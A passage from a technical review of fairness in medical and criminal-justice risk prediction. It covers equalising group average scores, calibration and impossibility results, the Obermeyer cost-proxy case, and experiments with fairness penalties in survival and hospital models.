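The largest value, 0.070, is for patients aged 30 to 44, of whom 13% had a long stay, compared with 20% of all patients. An auditor using a limit of 0.05 would therefore reject a well-calibrated model of long stays when checking age, but accept it when checking sex or race.

The identity can also be applied to a model that has errors. The researchers' ordinary model of readmission overstated the risk in every racial and ethnic group, by between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. Black patients' readmission rate was 0.8 points above the overall rate, and the model overstated their risk by about 0.4 points more than it did for patients in general. Their average prediction was therefore about 1.2 points above the overall average, with roughly two thirds of the difference due to outcomes and one third to miscalibration. (The split is approximate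 because the rates describe all the patients and the errors only a test set.)

### The cost in accuracy

Equal averages also set a floor under the Brier score. Let p be a person's true risk, meaning the probability of the event given everything on record about them, including their group. For any score s based on the same information:

E[(s − y)²] = E[(p − y)²] + E[(s − p)²]

The first term on the right is the Brier score of the true risk, which is the lowest any model can achieve. The second is the amount added when a model's scores differ from the true risk. The cross term is zero because the outcomes of people with the same records average to their true risk.

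Within a group, the average of the squared differences between s and p is at least the square of their average difference, which is e_g. If w_g is the group's share of the population, the extra Brier score is at least Σ w_g · e_g². When every group has the same average score m, this becomes:

Σ w_g · (m − ȳ_g)² = Σ w_g · (ȳ_g − ȳ)² + (m − ȳ)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome rates between groups. The second is zero when the common average equals the overall outcome rate. So the Brier score of a model with equal group averages exceeds that of the true risk by at least the between-group variance.

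If two groups of equal size have outcome rates of 0.10 and 0.30, the overall rate is 0.20 and a calibrated model has an F_G of 0.10. To bring F_G to zero while keeping the overall average correct, the model must overstate the first group's risk by 0.10 on average and understate the second's by 0.10. This raises the Brier score by at least 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.01 compared with predicting everyone's true risk. The increase is exactly 0.01 if the model adds 0.10 to everyone's true risk in the first group and subtracts 0.10 from everyone's in the second, provided all scores stay between 0 and 1.

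The minimum increase in Brier score is often small. For sex and long stays in the Stanford data it is 0.0015, compared with a Brier score of 0.16 for a model that gives everyone the overall rate. But a small average increase can hide a large error in a small group. With two groups, the between-group variance is w(1 − w)d², where w is one group's share of the population and d is the gap between the outcome rates. If the group with the rate of 0.30 makes up only 5% of the population, the extra Brier score can be as low as 0.0019, yet the model understates that group's risk by 0.19 on average. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) makes the same point about a more general bound, which covers predictions of any numerical outcome when the predictions must have the same distribution in two groups. The bound holds for any training algorithm and is zero when the outcome is independent of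 group membership.

These bounds compare a model with the true risk, which nobody knows. A trained model has its own errors, so its measured loss can be larger or smaller.

### Patients near a treatment threshold

Treatment decisions can show the effect of a 0.01 increase in the Brier score. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.20, and each of the two groups has 1,000 people with the true risks below. The adjusted score equalises the group averages with the smallest possible increase in the Brier score, by adding 0.10 to every score in the lower-risk group and subtracting 0.10 from every score in the higher-risk group.

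| Group | People | True risk | Adjusted score | Treated by true risk | Treated by adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate 0.10 | 600 | 0.04 | 0.14 | no | no |
| | 300 | 0.15 | 0.25 | no | yes |
| | 100 | 0.31 | 0.41 | yes | yes |
| Outcome rate 0.30 | 300 | 0.14 | 0.04 | no | no |
| | 400 | 0.27 | 0.17 | yes | no |
| | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | yes | yes |

Using the true risks, doctors treat 800 people, 289 of whom would have the event without treatment. Using the adjusted scores, they treat 700, 226 of whom would. The adjustment adds treatment for 300 people in the low-rate group, 45 of whom need it, and removes it for 400 people in the high-rate group, 108 of whom need it. A threshold of 0.20 implies that doctors will accept up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The ratio is nearly six to one among the 300 people who gain treatment and less than three to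 one among the 400 who lose it.

Although both groups' adjusted scores average 0.20, doctors now treat 40% of the low-rate group and 30% of the high-rate group, where the event is three times as common. Full demographic parity, which *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) calls statistical parity, would equalise the treated shares at any threshold. But in this example it would raise the Brier score by at least 0.012 instead of 0.01.

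### Two impossibility results about error rates

Writers on algorithmic fairness often cite two theorems that seem equivalent to the identity above, but both are about calibration and error rates rather than equal averages.

Both grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, the court tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not. Defenders of the tool, including its developer, replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races.

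Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the two demands are compatible only in special cases. They required calibration within groups and two kinds of balance. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the event get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't have it. Let u be the common average score of people with the event, v the common average of those without it, and b a group's outcome rate. Because the score is calibrated, the group's average score is b, so:

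b = b·u + (1 − b)·v

Solving for v gives v = (1 − u)·b/(1 − b). With outcome rates of 0.10 and 0.30, v must equal both (1 − u)/9 and 3(1 − u)/7, which is possible only if u is 1 and v is 0, meaning prediction is perfect. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can hold together only if the outcome rates are equal. Approximate versions of the conditions can hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or the outcome rates are nearly equal.

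Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, obtained a related result for scores with a cut-off. The formula connects a group's outcome rate p, the share of high-risk people who have the event (PPV), the share of people without the event whom the score flags (FPR) and the share of people with the event whom it misses (FNR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In data from Broward County, Florida, on 6,150 defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that in each group 60% of the people flagged reoffend and 35% of reoffenders are not flagged. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. With these reoffending rates, no cut-off that gives both groups the same PPV can also give them the same false positive and false negative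 rates.

Equal averages conflict with calibration even more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal outcome rates, but only equal outcome rates allow equal averages and calibration together. A perfect model scores everyone who will have the event 1 and everyone else 0, so each group's average score equals its outcome rate. With outcome rates of 0.10 and 0.30, its F_G is 0.10. For the Broward County defendants, a calibrated or perfect score would have an F_G of 0.072.

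Equal averages are also hard to reconcile with the two balance conditions when outcome rates differ. If a score meets all three requirements, people who have the event must have the same average score as people who don't, so the score is close to useless.

Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which of the conflicting criteria to give up. They say equal average scores are often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment, though the law sometimes requires them.

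### The case against equal averages as a goal

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) argue against equal averages by assuming that both kinds of prediction error harm patients. If a model understates the risk, doctors may leave a disease untreated until it causes an emergency. If it overstates the risk, the patient bears the costs and side effects of unnecessary treatment. A perfect model is therefore best for every patient, but it violates demographic parity if the outcome is more common in one group than another. The paper favours equalised odds, the version of separation that requires equal error rates, because a perfect model meets it.

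The conflict is easiest to see with age. Hu and Chen object to similar predictions for different age groups. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. If a model's average prediction in every age band were the overall rate of 2.1%, it would report about half the true risk for the older patients and three and a half times the true risk for the younger ones.

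Even if differences between racial groups, unlike those between age groups, usually result from unjust conditions, it doesn't follow that scores should hide them. In their study of the Stanford data, Pfohl and colleagues say that observed racial differences mainly reflect structural racism, while some differences between the sexes may come from physiology. If poverty and bad housing cause more heart disease in one group, its members need more treatment, and a model with equal averages would understate their risk. In a programme where a high score brings help, equalising the averages takes help away from people the injustice harmed.

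In court the effect is reversed, since a high score can bring a longer sentence. Equal averages would lower the scores of the group with the higher recorded rate. Chouldechova finds statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending and sets it aside, although lowering those scores might seem a fair response to unequal conditions. Statistical parity better suits hiring or university admissions, where an institution may want, or the law may require, equal proportions from each group.

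Pfohl and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that their picture of medicine is too simple. It leaves out patients' preferences, the limited capacity of health systems, differences in how well treatment works, and the possibility that past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes. The best arguments in defence of looking at group averages are based on these omissions.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

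Calibration compares predictions with recorded events, so it is only as reliable as the records. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two equal groups need care, but doctors record only half the cases in the second group. The recorded rates are 0.20 and 0.10. A model calibrated to the records has an F_G of 0.05 and places the second group too low on a waiting list. Giving both groups an average of 0.15 would understate their need by the same amount, and people from the two groups could compete on the same terms. Equal averages are an improvement here, but the original model would wrongly appear better in a calibration check.

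When the records contain errors, a group's deviation F_G is the sum of the deviations in its true rate of need, in the error in its records, and in the model's calibration error relative to those records. Setting F_G to zero is right only if true need is equal across groups. If true need were 0.20 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, and doctors recorded every case in the first group but only half in the second, both recorded rates would be 0.20. A model calibrated to those records would rate the two groups equally and have an F_G of zero, even though the second group's rate of need was twice as high.

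The algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for need came close to this second case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 identified only as White. The hospital used the score to choose patients for a programme that gave extra attention from nurses and doctors. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

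The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But according to their medical records, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes control and kidney function at the same score. For the same number of illnesses, their care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups.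 This raised the Black share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the strongest evidence that recorded outcomes can mislead, and defenders of demographic parity can fairly use it against relying on calibration alone. However, the group averages would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients were at the 52nd percentile of the score on average, and White patients at the 50th. With those rounded figures, F_G is about 1.8 percentile points, which few auditors would question. But Black patients had 1.90 active illnesses on average and White patients 1.20. A score that counted illnesses correctly would have been fairer and would have had a larger gap, with the Black average about 0.6 illnesses above an overall average of 1.3.

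The researchers fixed the problem by changing what the model predicted. They trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome, and looked at who scored in the top 3% on each.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
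| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome that the algorithm predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group and made the algorithm only moderately worse at finding expensive patients. The company that made the algorithm repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A version that predicted a mix of health and costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues say the fix does not require a statistical method that removes the link between predictions and race.

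That recommendation assumes there is a better outcome to predict. The hospital had laboratory results and diagnoses, but many programmes have only the biased record. Without outside evidence of true need, no one can tell from the recorded data whether a gap between groups is too large, too small or about right.

### Dividing scarce places

Even accurate risk scores don't settle who should get care when there isn't enough. A state might decide that each age group should have its fair share of places regardless of risk, or it might prefer to help the people who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding those people requires estimating the programme's effect on each person, and that health systems avoid this by assuming that the people with the greatest needs benefit most.

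A programme can share out places differently without distorting the risks. Suppose it has 600 places for the 2,000 people in the threshold example. If it ranks everyone by true risk, the places go to 100 people in the low-rate group and 500 in the high-rate group, and they reach 235 people who would have the event. If it reserves 300 places for each group and ranks people within the groups, it reaches 211. Ranking everyone by the adjusted scores fills the places in the same way as the reservation, since the 600 highest adjusted scores include 300 people from each group. But with the reservation, doctors can still see that a patient's risk is 0.27 when the adjusted score would have been 0.17. The public can also see, and debate, that equal shares reach 24 fewer people who would have the event.

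Maryland already does something like this by reserving 20% of its openings for people in order of arrival, without changing anyone's score. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) suggests that one might report an estimated risk and a separate suggested ranking, because ranking people directly by risk is likely to be unfair.

One of the paper's reasons is that people tend to get less extreme scores where prediction is harder. In the earlier example of two clinics with the same average risk, the clinic where everyone scored 20% might simply have less detailed medical records. The scores could be calibrated at both clinics, and F_G would be zero, yet none of that clinic's patients would pass a 30% cut-off.

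### Investigating the reasons for a gap

A hospital can also compute F_G without trying to make it small, and treat a gap as a reason to investigate. Following the identity, it would first check whether the outcome rates differ as much as the predictions do, then whether the records can be trusted, and then why the rates differ. Pfohl and colleagues accept auditing with fairness measures only where the auditor can relate the results to the effect of the care that the model triggers. Otherwise, they argue, meeting a fairness criterion gives a model little more than the appearance of neutrality, and it may be better not to use an algorithm at all.

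Chakradeo and colleagues describe a case that shows why it matters to ask what causes a difference between group averages. An American tool from 2007 estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean section. It included race and ethnicity, and gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance. Reliance on it steered non-White women towards further caesareans, which carry more surgical risk and a slower recovery. The lower success rates were probably due to income, education and insurance, but the tool attributed them to race. Its developers removed race in 2021. If the original tool had matched the recorded rates perfectly, it would have passed a calibration check, and only someone who asked why the groups' averages differed would have found the problem.

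Causal methods try to answer that question with numbers. Plečko's *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* divides the gap in survival between two groups at a given time into three parts. The direct part is the difference that remains between people with the same background and the same illness. The indirect part comes from factors that group membership may influence, such as how ill people are when they arrive. The spurious part comes from background characteristics, such as age, that differ between the groups but are not caused by group membership.

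The method starts from one group's average survival and replaces that group's features with the other group's, step by step. The invented figures below compare survival six months after intensive care for Indigenous patients and other patients.

| Survival at a given age and illness | Illness on arrival | Age and background | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| as for Indigenous patients | as for Indigenous patients | as for Indigenous patients | 92% |
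| as for other patients | as for Indigenous patients | as for Indigenous patients | 91% |
| as for other patients | as for other patients | as for Indigenous patients | 94% |
| as for other patients | as for other patients | as for other patients | 92% |

The first and last rows are the two groups' actual survival rates, which are equal. The changes from row to row are −1, +3 and −2 points. Indigenous patients in this example arrive with more serious illness, which lowers their survival rate by three points. But they are also younger and do slightly better at the same age and level of illness, and these two advantages make up the difference. A model that predicted survival accurately would have an F_G of zero, which would not show that one group was arriving sicker.

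Plečko found this pattern in data on 249,958 admissions to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. About 4% of the patients were Indigenous. Over the first three weeks, Indigenous patients' survival fell further and further below that of other patients, but the gap then closed, and from about day 80 it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Indigenous patients' greater burden of illness lowered their survival by almost three percentage points after 50 days and by more at 180 days, a large effect given that fewer than 10% of all patients died. Their younger age and a direct effect in their favour offset it. An analyst could split a model's average predictions in the same way, since the method needs only each person's predicted survival, group, background and illness.

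The split depends on assumptions that data can't confirm. An analyst must decide which characteristics count as background and which as consequences of group membership, and assume that no unmeasured factor influences several of them. Plečko names two possible violations in the Australian study. Genetic differences might affect both Indigenous status and vulnerability to disease, and living far from a hospital might affect both how ill people are on arrival and how well they do after they go home. If remoteness explains part of the three points, better transport or more local clinics might help these patients more than any change to a risk model.

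## What happens when models are trained to equalise group averages

A hospital that finds a gap between group averages can also retrain the model to reduce the gap. Keya and colleagues designed F_G partly for this purpose. Most of the evidence on the effects of such training comes from experiments that they and two other teams published between 2020 and 2024.

### Adding the deviation to the training loss

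A program trains an ordinary Cox model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed events (the partial likelihood). Keya and colleagues add a fairness penalty:

loss = −log(partial likelihood) + λ · F_G

The modeller chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the result is the ordinary model. As λ grows, the best weights fit the events less well and bring the group averages closer together.

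The trade-off is easiest to follow with the Brier score as the loss. Suppose two equal groups have outcome rates of 0.10 and 0.30. If the model raises every prediction in the first group by x and lowers every prediction in the second by x, F_G becomes 0.10 − x and the Brier score rises by x². Minimising x² + λ(0.10 − x) gives x = λ/2, until x reaches 0.10 and the gap is zero.

Pfohl and colleagues squared the deviations in one of their penalties, which makes a large difference. Minimising x² + λ(0.10 − x)² gives x = 0.10·λ/(1 + λ), which approaches 0.10 as λ grows but never reaches it.

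| Strength λ | F_G with plain penalty | Rise in Brier score | F_G with squared penalty | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.083 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.009 | 0.0083 |

A penalty strength of 0.2 removes the whole gap with one form of penalty and hardly reduces it with the other. The effect of a given strength also depends on the scale of the score, so readers can't compare the strengths in different papers.

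F_G doesn't depend on outcomes, so a program can compute the penalty on people whose outcomes aren't known yet. Keya and colleagues suggest doing this for their individual measure with people on the waiting list, and it would work for F_G too. Maryland could fit a model to past admissions while equalising the group averages among people now on its registry.

One way a linear Cox model can close a gap between age groups is to predict a lower risk for older patients than for younger patients with the same test results. Suppose a model's log partial hazard is 1.0 for being over 65 plus 0.5 for each unit of a blood marker, and older patients' markers are one unit higher on average. Deleting age from the model leaves a gap of 0.5 between the groups' average log partial hazards, because older patients still have higher markers. To close the gap while keeping the marker's weight, the model needs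 a weight of −0.5 on being over 65. (This equalises the average partial hazards exactly if the marker's distribution is the same in both groups apart from the one-unit shift.) Of two patients with the same marker level, the older one then has 0.61 times the predicted hazard of the younger, compared with 2.7 times in the original model.

The other way is to shrink all the weights together. This never closes the gap completely, but it changes nobody's place in the ranking.

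### The 5 percent rule

Keya and colleagues fixed a rule in advance for choosing λ. They trained models with a range of values of λ and tested each on a development set, a fifth of the training data that they had held back. They discarded any model whose concordance index was more than 5% below the ordinary model's. Of the rest, they kept the one with the lowest value of the fairness measure used in its own penalty.

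The five percent loss in concordance index is larger than it sounds, because a model that predicts no better than chance has an index of 0.5. The loss should be compared with how far the model's index is above 0.5.

| Data | Ordinary model's concordance index | Loss the rule allows | Share of the lead over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.665 | 0.033 | 20% |
| Death after a blood test (FLC) | 0.803 | 0.040 | 13% |
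| Death in severely ill patients (SUPPORT) | 0.603 | 0.030 | 29% |

The rule is therefore most lenient where the model's lead over chance is smallest. A rule stated in terms of that lead would treat the three datasets alike.

A worse problem is that the rule does not include calibration. Shrinking all the weights lowers F_G without changing concordance, so a search under this rule can favour a model that predicts nearly the same risk for everyone. A second limit, on the Brier score or on each group's average calibration error, would prevent that.

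### The first experiments

The records of programmes like Maryland's are not public, so Keya and colleagues used two other datasets instead. In the COMPAS data, 26.75% of people reoffended, half of them within 173 days. Keya and colleagues argue that although courts use COMPAS for bail and sentencing, a similar score could be used to allocate help from social workers. The group penalty for this dataset compared two races. In the blood test data, the median time to death among those who died was 2,165 days, and the group penalty compared patients over 65 with the rest. Each dataset has only six features. The team held out a fifth of the people as a test set and trained the group models on all the remaining data at once, because group averages from small batches are unreliable.

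They also trained models with their two other measures as penalties. The table gives results on the test sets.

| Data and penalty | Concordance index | Brier score | F_G | Log-ratio measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 0.665 | 0.188 | 0.420 | 1.08 |
| COMPAS, group | 0.658 | 0.181 | 0.077 | 0.24 |
| COMPAS, intersectional | 0.645 | 0.179 | 0.042 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS, individual | 0.634 | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.73 |
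| Blood test, none | 0.803 | 0.224 | 3.003 | 2.83 |
| Blood test, group | 0.777 | 0.195 | 0.288 | 0.75 |
| Blood test, intersectional | 0.789 | 0.198 | 0.396 | 0.66 |
| Blood test, individual | 0.790 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.38 |

On COMPAS, the group penalty reduced F_G by about 80%, and the model put only seven more pairs per thousand in the wrong order. On the blood test data, F_G fell by 90%, but the model put 26 more pairs per thousand in the wrong order.

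The log-ratio measure makes the second result easier to interpret. The ratio between the highest and lowest average partial hazards fell from about 17 in the ordinary model to about 2 with the group penalty. Patients over 65 do die much sooner, so the smaller ratio seems unlikely to describe them better.

The Brier scores seem to contradict this, since every penalised model has a better score on the test set than the ordinary one. Keya and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to overfitting. The ordinary model had the best scores on the training data, and the penalties narrowed the gap between training and test scores. On the blood test data, for instance, the ordinary model's Brier score was 0.130 in training and 0.224 on the test set, compared with 0.161 and 0.195 for the group model.

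Overfitting probably isn't the explanation, because a model with six features is unlikely to overfit about 5,000 patients much, and this one ranked the test patients slightly better than the training patients (0.803 against 0.794). The problem seems to be the predicted probabilities, which depend on the baseline hazard as well as the weights. If those probabilities were too extreme on the test set, any penalty that pulled them together would improve the Brier score, whether or not it made the model fairer.

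### Why a penalty on individuals lowered the group measure

On the blood test data, the individual penalty produced a lower F_G than the group penalty (0.147 against 0.288), even though it compares only pairs of people and doesn't use group membership. Keya and colleagues suggest that fairness between individuals is a harder constraint, and that meeting it automatically produces fairness between groups.

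A less favourable explanation is that training shrinks the weights, because the easiest way to stop any pair from differing too much is to make all the partial hazards similar. Hu and Chen point out that the penalty only limits how fast the prediction can change as the features change, a property called Lipschitz continuity.

Shrinkage doesn't affect the concordance index, but it lowers the partial likelihood, which depends on the order of patients' predicted risks and the size of the differences between them. The published figures roughly fit this pattern. The individual penalty reduced concordance by half as much as the group penalty (0.013 against 0.026), but it lowered the average log partial likelihood further, from −6.37 to −6.92, compared with −6.80 for the group penalty. It also cut the log-ratio measure by 87%, compared with 74%. Most of the individual model's advantage on F_G therefore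 probably comes from shrinkage, although the small fall in concordance shows that it also reordered some patients.

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of a waiting list, so a low F_G obtained this way has no effect on who gets a place.

A simple, direct test would be to multiply each penalised model's log partial hazards by one number, chosen to fit held-out events as well as possible, and then recompute F_G. Any part of the gap that reappeared would have been removed only by shrinkage. Keya and colleagues did not run this test.

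On COMPAS the order was different, and the individual penalty left the largest F_G of the three penalised models. The ordinary COMPAS model had much less spread, scoring only 0.10 on the individual measure, compared with 1.41 for the blood test model. The researchers had to raise the penalty strength to 25 to get their chosen model, which ranked people worse than any of the others.

### What the group penalty does to accuracy in each group

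In 2024 Hu and Chen tested the penalties again on more data and with different measures. Besides the blood test data, they used SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 severely ill hospital patients, and data on 28,018 breast cancer patients from SEER, the cancer registry programme of the US National Cancer Institute. They used the same test set throughout for each dataset and repeated the training ten times, each time holding out a different part of the training data to choose λ. They kept the 5% rule but chose the model with the lowest concordance imparity, which is the largest difference between groups in how accurately the model ranks their members. The table gives concordance imparity in percentage points for linear Cox models.

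| Data and groups | Concordance, ordinary | Concordance, group penalty | Imparity, ordinary | Imparity, group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, age | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| SUPPORT, gender | 0.603 | 0.603 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| SUPPORT, race | 0.603 | 0.601 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| SUPPORT, age | 0.603 | 0.588 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| SEER, race | 0.703 | 0.695 | 2.52 | 2.87 |
| SEER, age | 0.703 | 0.652 | 0.94 | 3.25 |

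Equalising the averages barely changed the difference in ranking accuracy between groups in SUPPORT and increased it in SEER. The increase for race, from 2.52 to 2.87, is weak evidence because the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.53 across the ten runs. The increase for age is clear, because the difference more than tripled and the standard deviation was only 0.08.

The likely mechanism is the same as in the blood marker example. Lowering older women's scores puts many pairs of an older and a younger patient in the wrong order. These mixed pairs make up a larger share of the pairs that involve the smaller group, so accuracy for that group falls more.

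The SEER model for age also broke the 5% limit, with a test-set concordance index 7% below the ordinary model's. Hu and Chen tried only three penalty strengths (0.4, 0.7 and 1), and none may have been mild enough. A model can also meet the limit on held-out data and fail it on new patients by chance, but that is unlikely here because ten runs gave nearly the same result.

The reported results for the individual penalty fit the shrinkage account. On the blood test data, the penalty improved the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.141 while concordance imparity stayed at 0.54, as expected from shrinkage.

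### Training without group labels

Hu and Chen's own method, distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the group penalty with a limit on the average loss in every subpopulation above a minimum share α of the population, such as 10%. This means nobody has to list the groups.

It may seem impossible to check every subpopulation, but there is a formula that avoids it. If ℓ_i is the loss for person i, the program minimises:

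C · √(average of max(ℓ_i − η, 0)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

The number η is a cut-off. People whose loss is below it contribute nothing, so training concentrates on the people the model predicts worst. The program alternates between finding the best η for the current weights and adjusting the weights for that η.

Suppose 90% of people have a loss of 1 and the other 10% have a loss of 3. When α is 10%, the smallest value of the formula is 3, which equals the average loss in the worst 10%. When α is 50%, the smallest value is 2.05, but the average loss in the worst 50% is 1.4. The formula gives an upper bound on the average loss in the worst-off fraction α, and this bound can be loose.

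Survival models raise a technical difficulty. The theory assumes that each person's loss depends only on that person, while in a Cox model it depends on everyone still at risk. Hu and Chen offer three solutions:

- The heuristic version ignores the difficulty.
- The split version divides the training data in half and computes each person's loss against the other half, so that the people in the comparison stay fixed.
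- The exact version estimates the baseline hazard together with the weights, which removes the link between people.

The Cox loss also affects whom the method helps. A censored person's loss is zero, so censored people cannot count as badly predicted if the cut-off is above zero. In the blood test data, that excludes nearly three quarters of the patients. Deaths early in the study tend to produce large losses because many people are still at risk, so the "worst-predicted" patients are largely those who died early. If everyone has the same score, a death among 5,000 people at risk has a loss of 8.5, while a death among 100 has a loss of 4.6.

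Here are the linear models, chosen by concordance imparity as before. The Brier scores average over the follow-up period.

| Data and groups | Version | Concordance index | Brier score | Imparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, age | ordinary | 0.803 | 0.174 | 0.54 |
| | heuristic | 0.796 | 0.141 | 0.05 |
| | split | 0.796 | 0.139 | 0.24 |
| | exact | 0.782 | 0.392 | 0.98 |
| SUPPORT, gender | ordinary | 0.603 | 0.230 | 1.43 |
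| | heuristic | 0.573 | 0.221 | 0.44 |
| | split | 0.570 | 0.457 | 0.39 |
| | exact | 0.588 | 0.312 | 0.86 |
| SEER, race | ordinary | 0.703 | 0.213 | 2.52 |
| | heuristic | 0.693 | 0.187 | 2.31 |
| | split | 0.687 | 0.187 | 2.83 |
| | exact | 0.683 | 0.242 | 1.30 |

The heuristic version reduced the imparity in all three and did better than the group penalty in each. Hu and Chen found that neither the heuristic nor the split version was clearly better, though only the split version has a theoretical guarantee.

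The models are less accurate than the concordance column suggests. In SUPPORT the heuristic model stayed within the 5% limit but lost 28% of the ordinary model's lead over chance. Some of the Brier scores are very poor. The split version scored 0.457 in SUPPORT, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by giving everybody a 50% chance at all times. DeepHit, a neural network that predicts the probability of the event in each interval of time, had the same problem. When Hu and Chen used another fairness measure to choose the DeepHit model for SEER's age groups, the robust version's Brier score was 0.412, compared with 0.172 for ordinary DeepHit. Its concordance index was 0.695 against 0.716, so it stayed within the 5% limit.

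One result helps explain why Brier scores can improve under a penalty. When Hu and Chen chose the heuristic model for the blood test data by the other fairness measure, which compares the predictions of similar people, the model scored exactly zero. A score of zero requires the predicted survival probabilities of the people compared to be almost the same, differing by no more than 0.01 for each unit of distance between their features. Yet the model's Brier score was 0.133, better than the ordinary model's 0.174. The ordinary model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, so if it were well calibrated, it should easily beat a model that predicts nearly the same for everyone. It must therefore have been badly calibrated, and the fairness methods improved the Brier score partly by correcting this.

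A model that gives all patients nearly the same prediction also has a low F_G, whatever the groups. Hu and Chen include F_G as a test measure in their appendix and report that their main findings hold with it. This adds little support for those findings, since a robust model that barely separates patients would automatically have a low F_G.

α controls a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, much as λ does. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 on the blood test and SEER data tended to improve the concordance index and worsen the fairness scores. Hu and Chen also tuned α with measures that use age, gender or race, so their method avoids group labels only while adjusting the weights. They leave open how to choose α when group labels are unavailable.

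### Penalties on hospital predictions

Survival data are only part of the evidence. In 2020 Pfohl and colleagues tested fairness penalties on yes-or-no predictions for 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. Their databases were:

- the Stanford hospital patients, with three outcomes and three attributes (age, sex, and race and ethnicity)
- about 8.1 million patients from American insurance claims, with two outcomes and two attributes, because race was not available
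- 26,170 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, with four outcomes and three attributes

The models were neural networks trained with penalties that targeted demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. For each criterion, one penalty compared the groups' whole distributions of scores with the overall distribution, and another compared only the averages. The average-based penalty for demographic parity, which uses the squared deviations, is the most similar to F_G. The team tried ten strengths of each penalty, from 0.001 to 10.

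The penalties all use the logarithms of the predictions, so groups with equal average logarithms can still have different average risks. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 0.10, while in another group half have a risk of 0.02 and half a risk of 0.50. The average logarithms are equal, but the average risks are 0.10 and 0.26. A model could therefore have a penalty of zero and still have a large F_G.

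The penalties usually reduced the violation they targeted, but those for equalised odds and equal opportunity also lowered the models' performance in every group, with few exceptions, and stronger penalties lowered it more. Both types also made the predicted risks less well calibrated within groups. Demographic parity penalties sometimes harmed performance and calibration as much as the others did, and sometimes changed them very little. For deaths in hospital by age, all three types made calibration less equal between groups, with most of the harm in a few groups.

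This mildness is surprising, because equal averages conflict directly with calibration. Part of the reason may be that the gaps in some of the combinations were small. Women's and men's readmission rates at Stanford were 4.5% and 5.7%, so a model can equalise its average predictions for the two groups by distorting them by less than a percentage point on average. This explanation doesn't fit age and death in hospital, because the death rate rises steeply with age.

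The best result for demographic parity was in predicting Black patients' readmissions at Stanford. The ordinary model ranked patients by risk less accurately within this group than within any other, with a concordance index of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. A penalty of strength 3.6 raised the index for Black patients to 0.69. The penalty may have helped by limiting the model's use of features that predicted badly for a small group. But only about 45 of the roughly 780 Black patients in the test set were readmitted, so the gain of 0.03 could easily be chance.

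Some of the penalties failed to reduce the disparity they targeted. An equal opportunity penalty by sex was meant to give readmitted women and men the same distribution of scores, but at a strength of 10 the difference between their distributions was larger than without the penalty (0.0069 against 0.0056). A similar penalty by age reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.041 to 0.001, although it did not target demographic parity, but ranking became much worse in every age group. This looks like the near-constant predictions in Hu and Chen's experiments, because a model that gives all patients similar scores also gives all groups similar scores.

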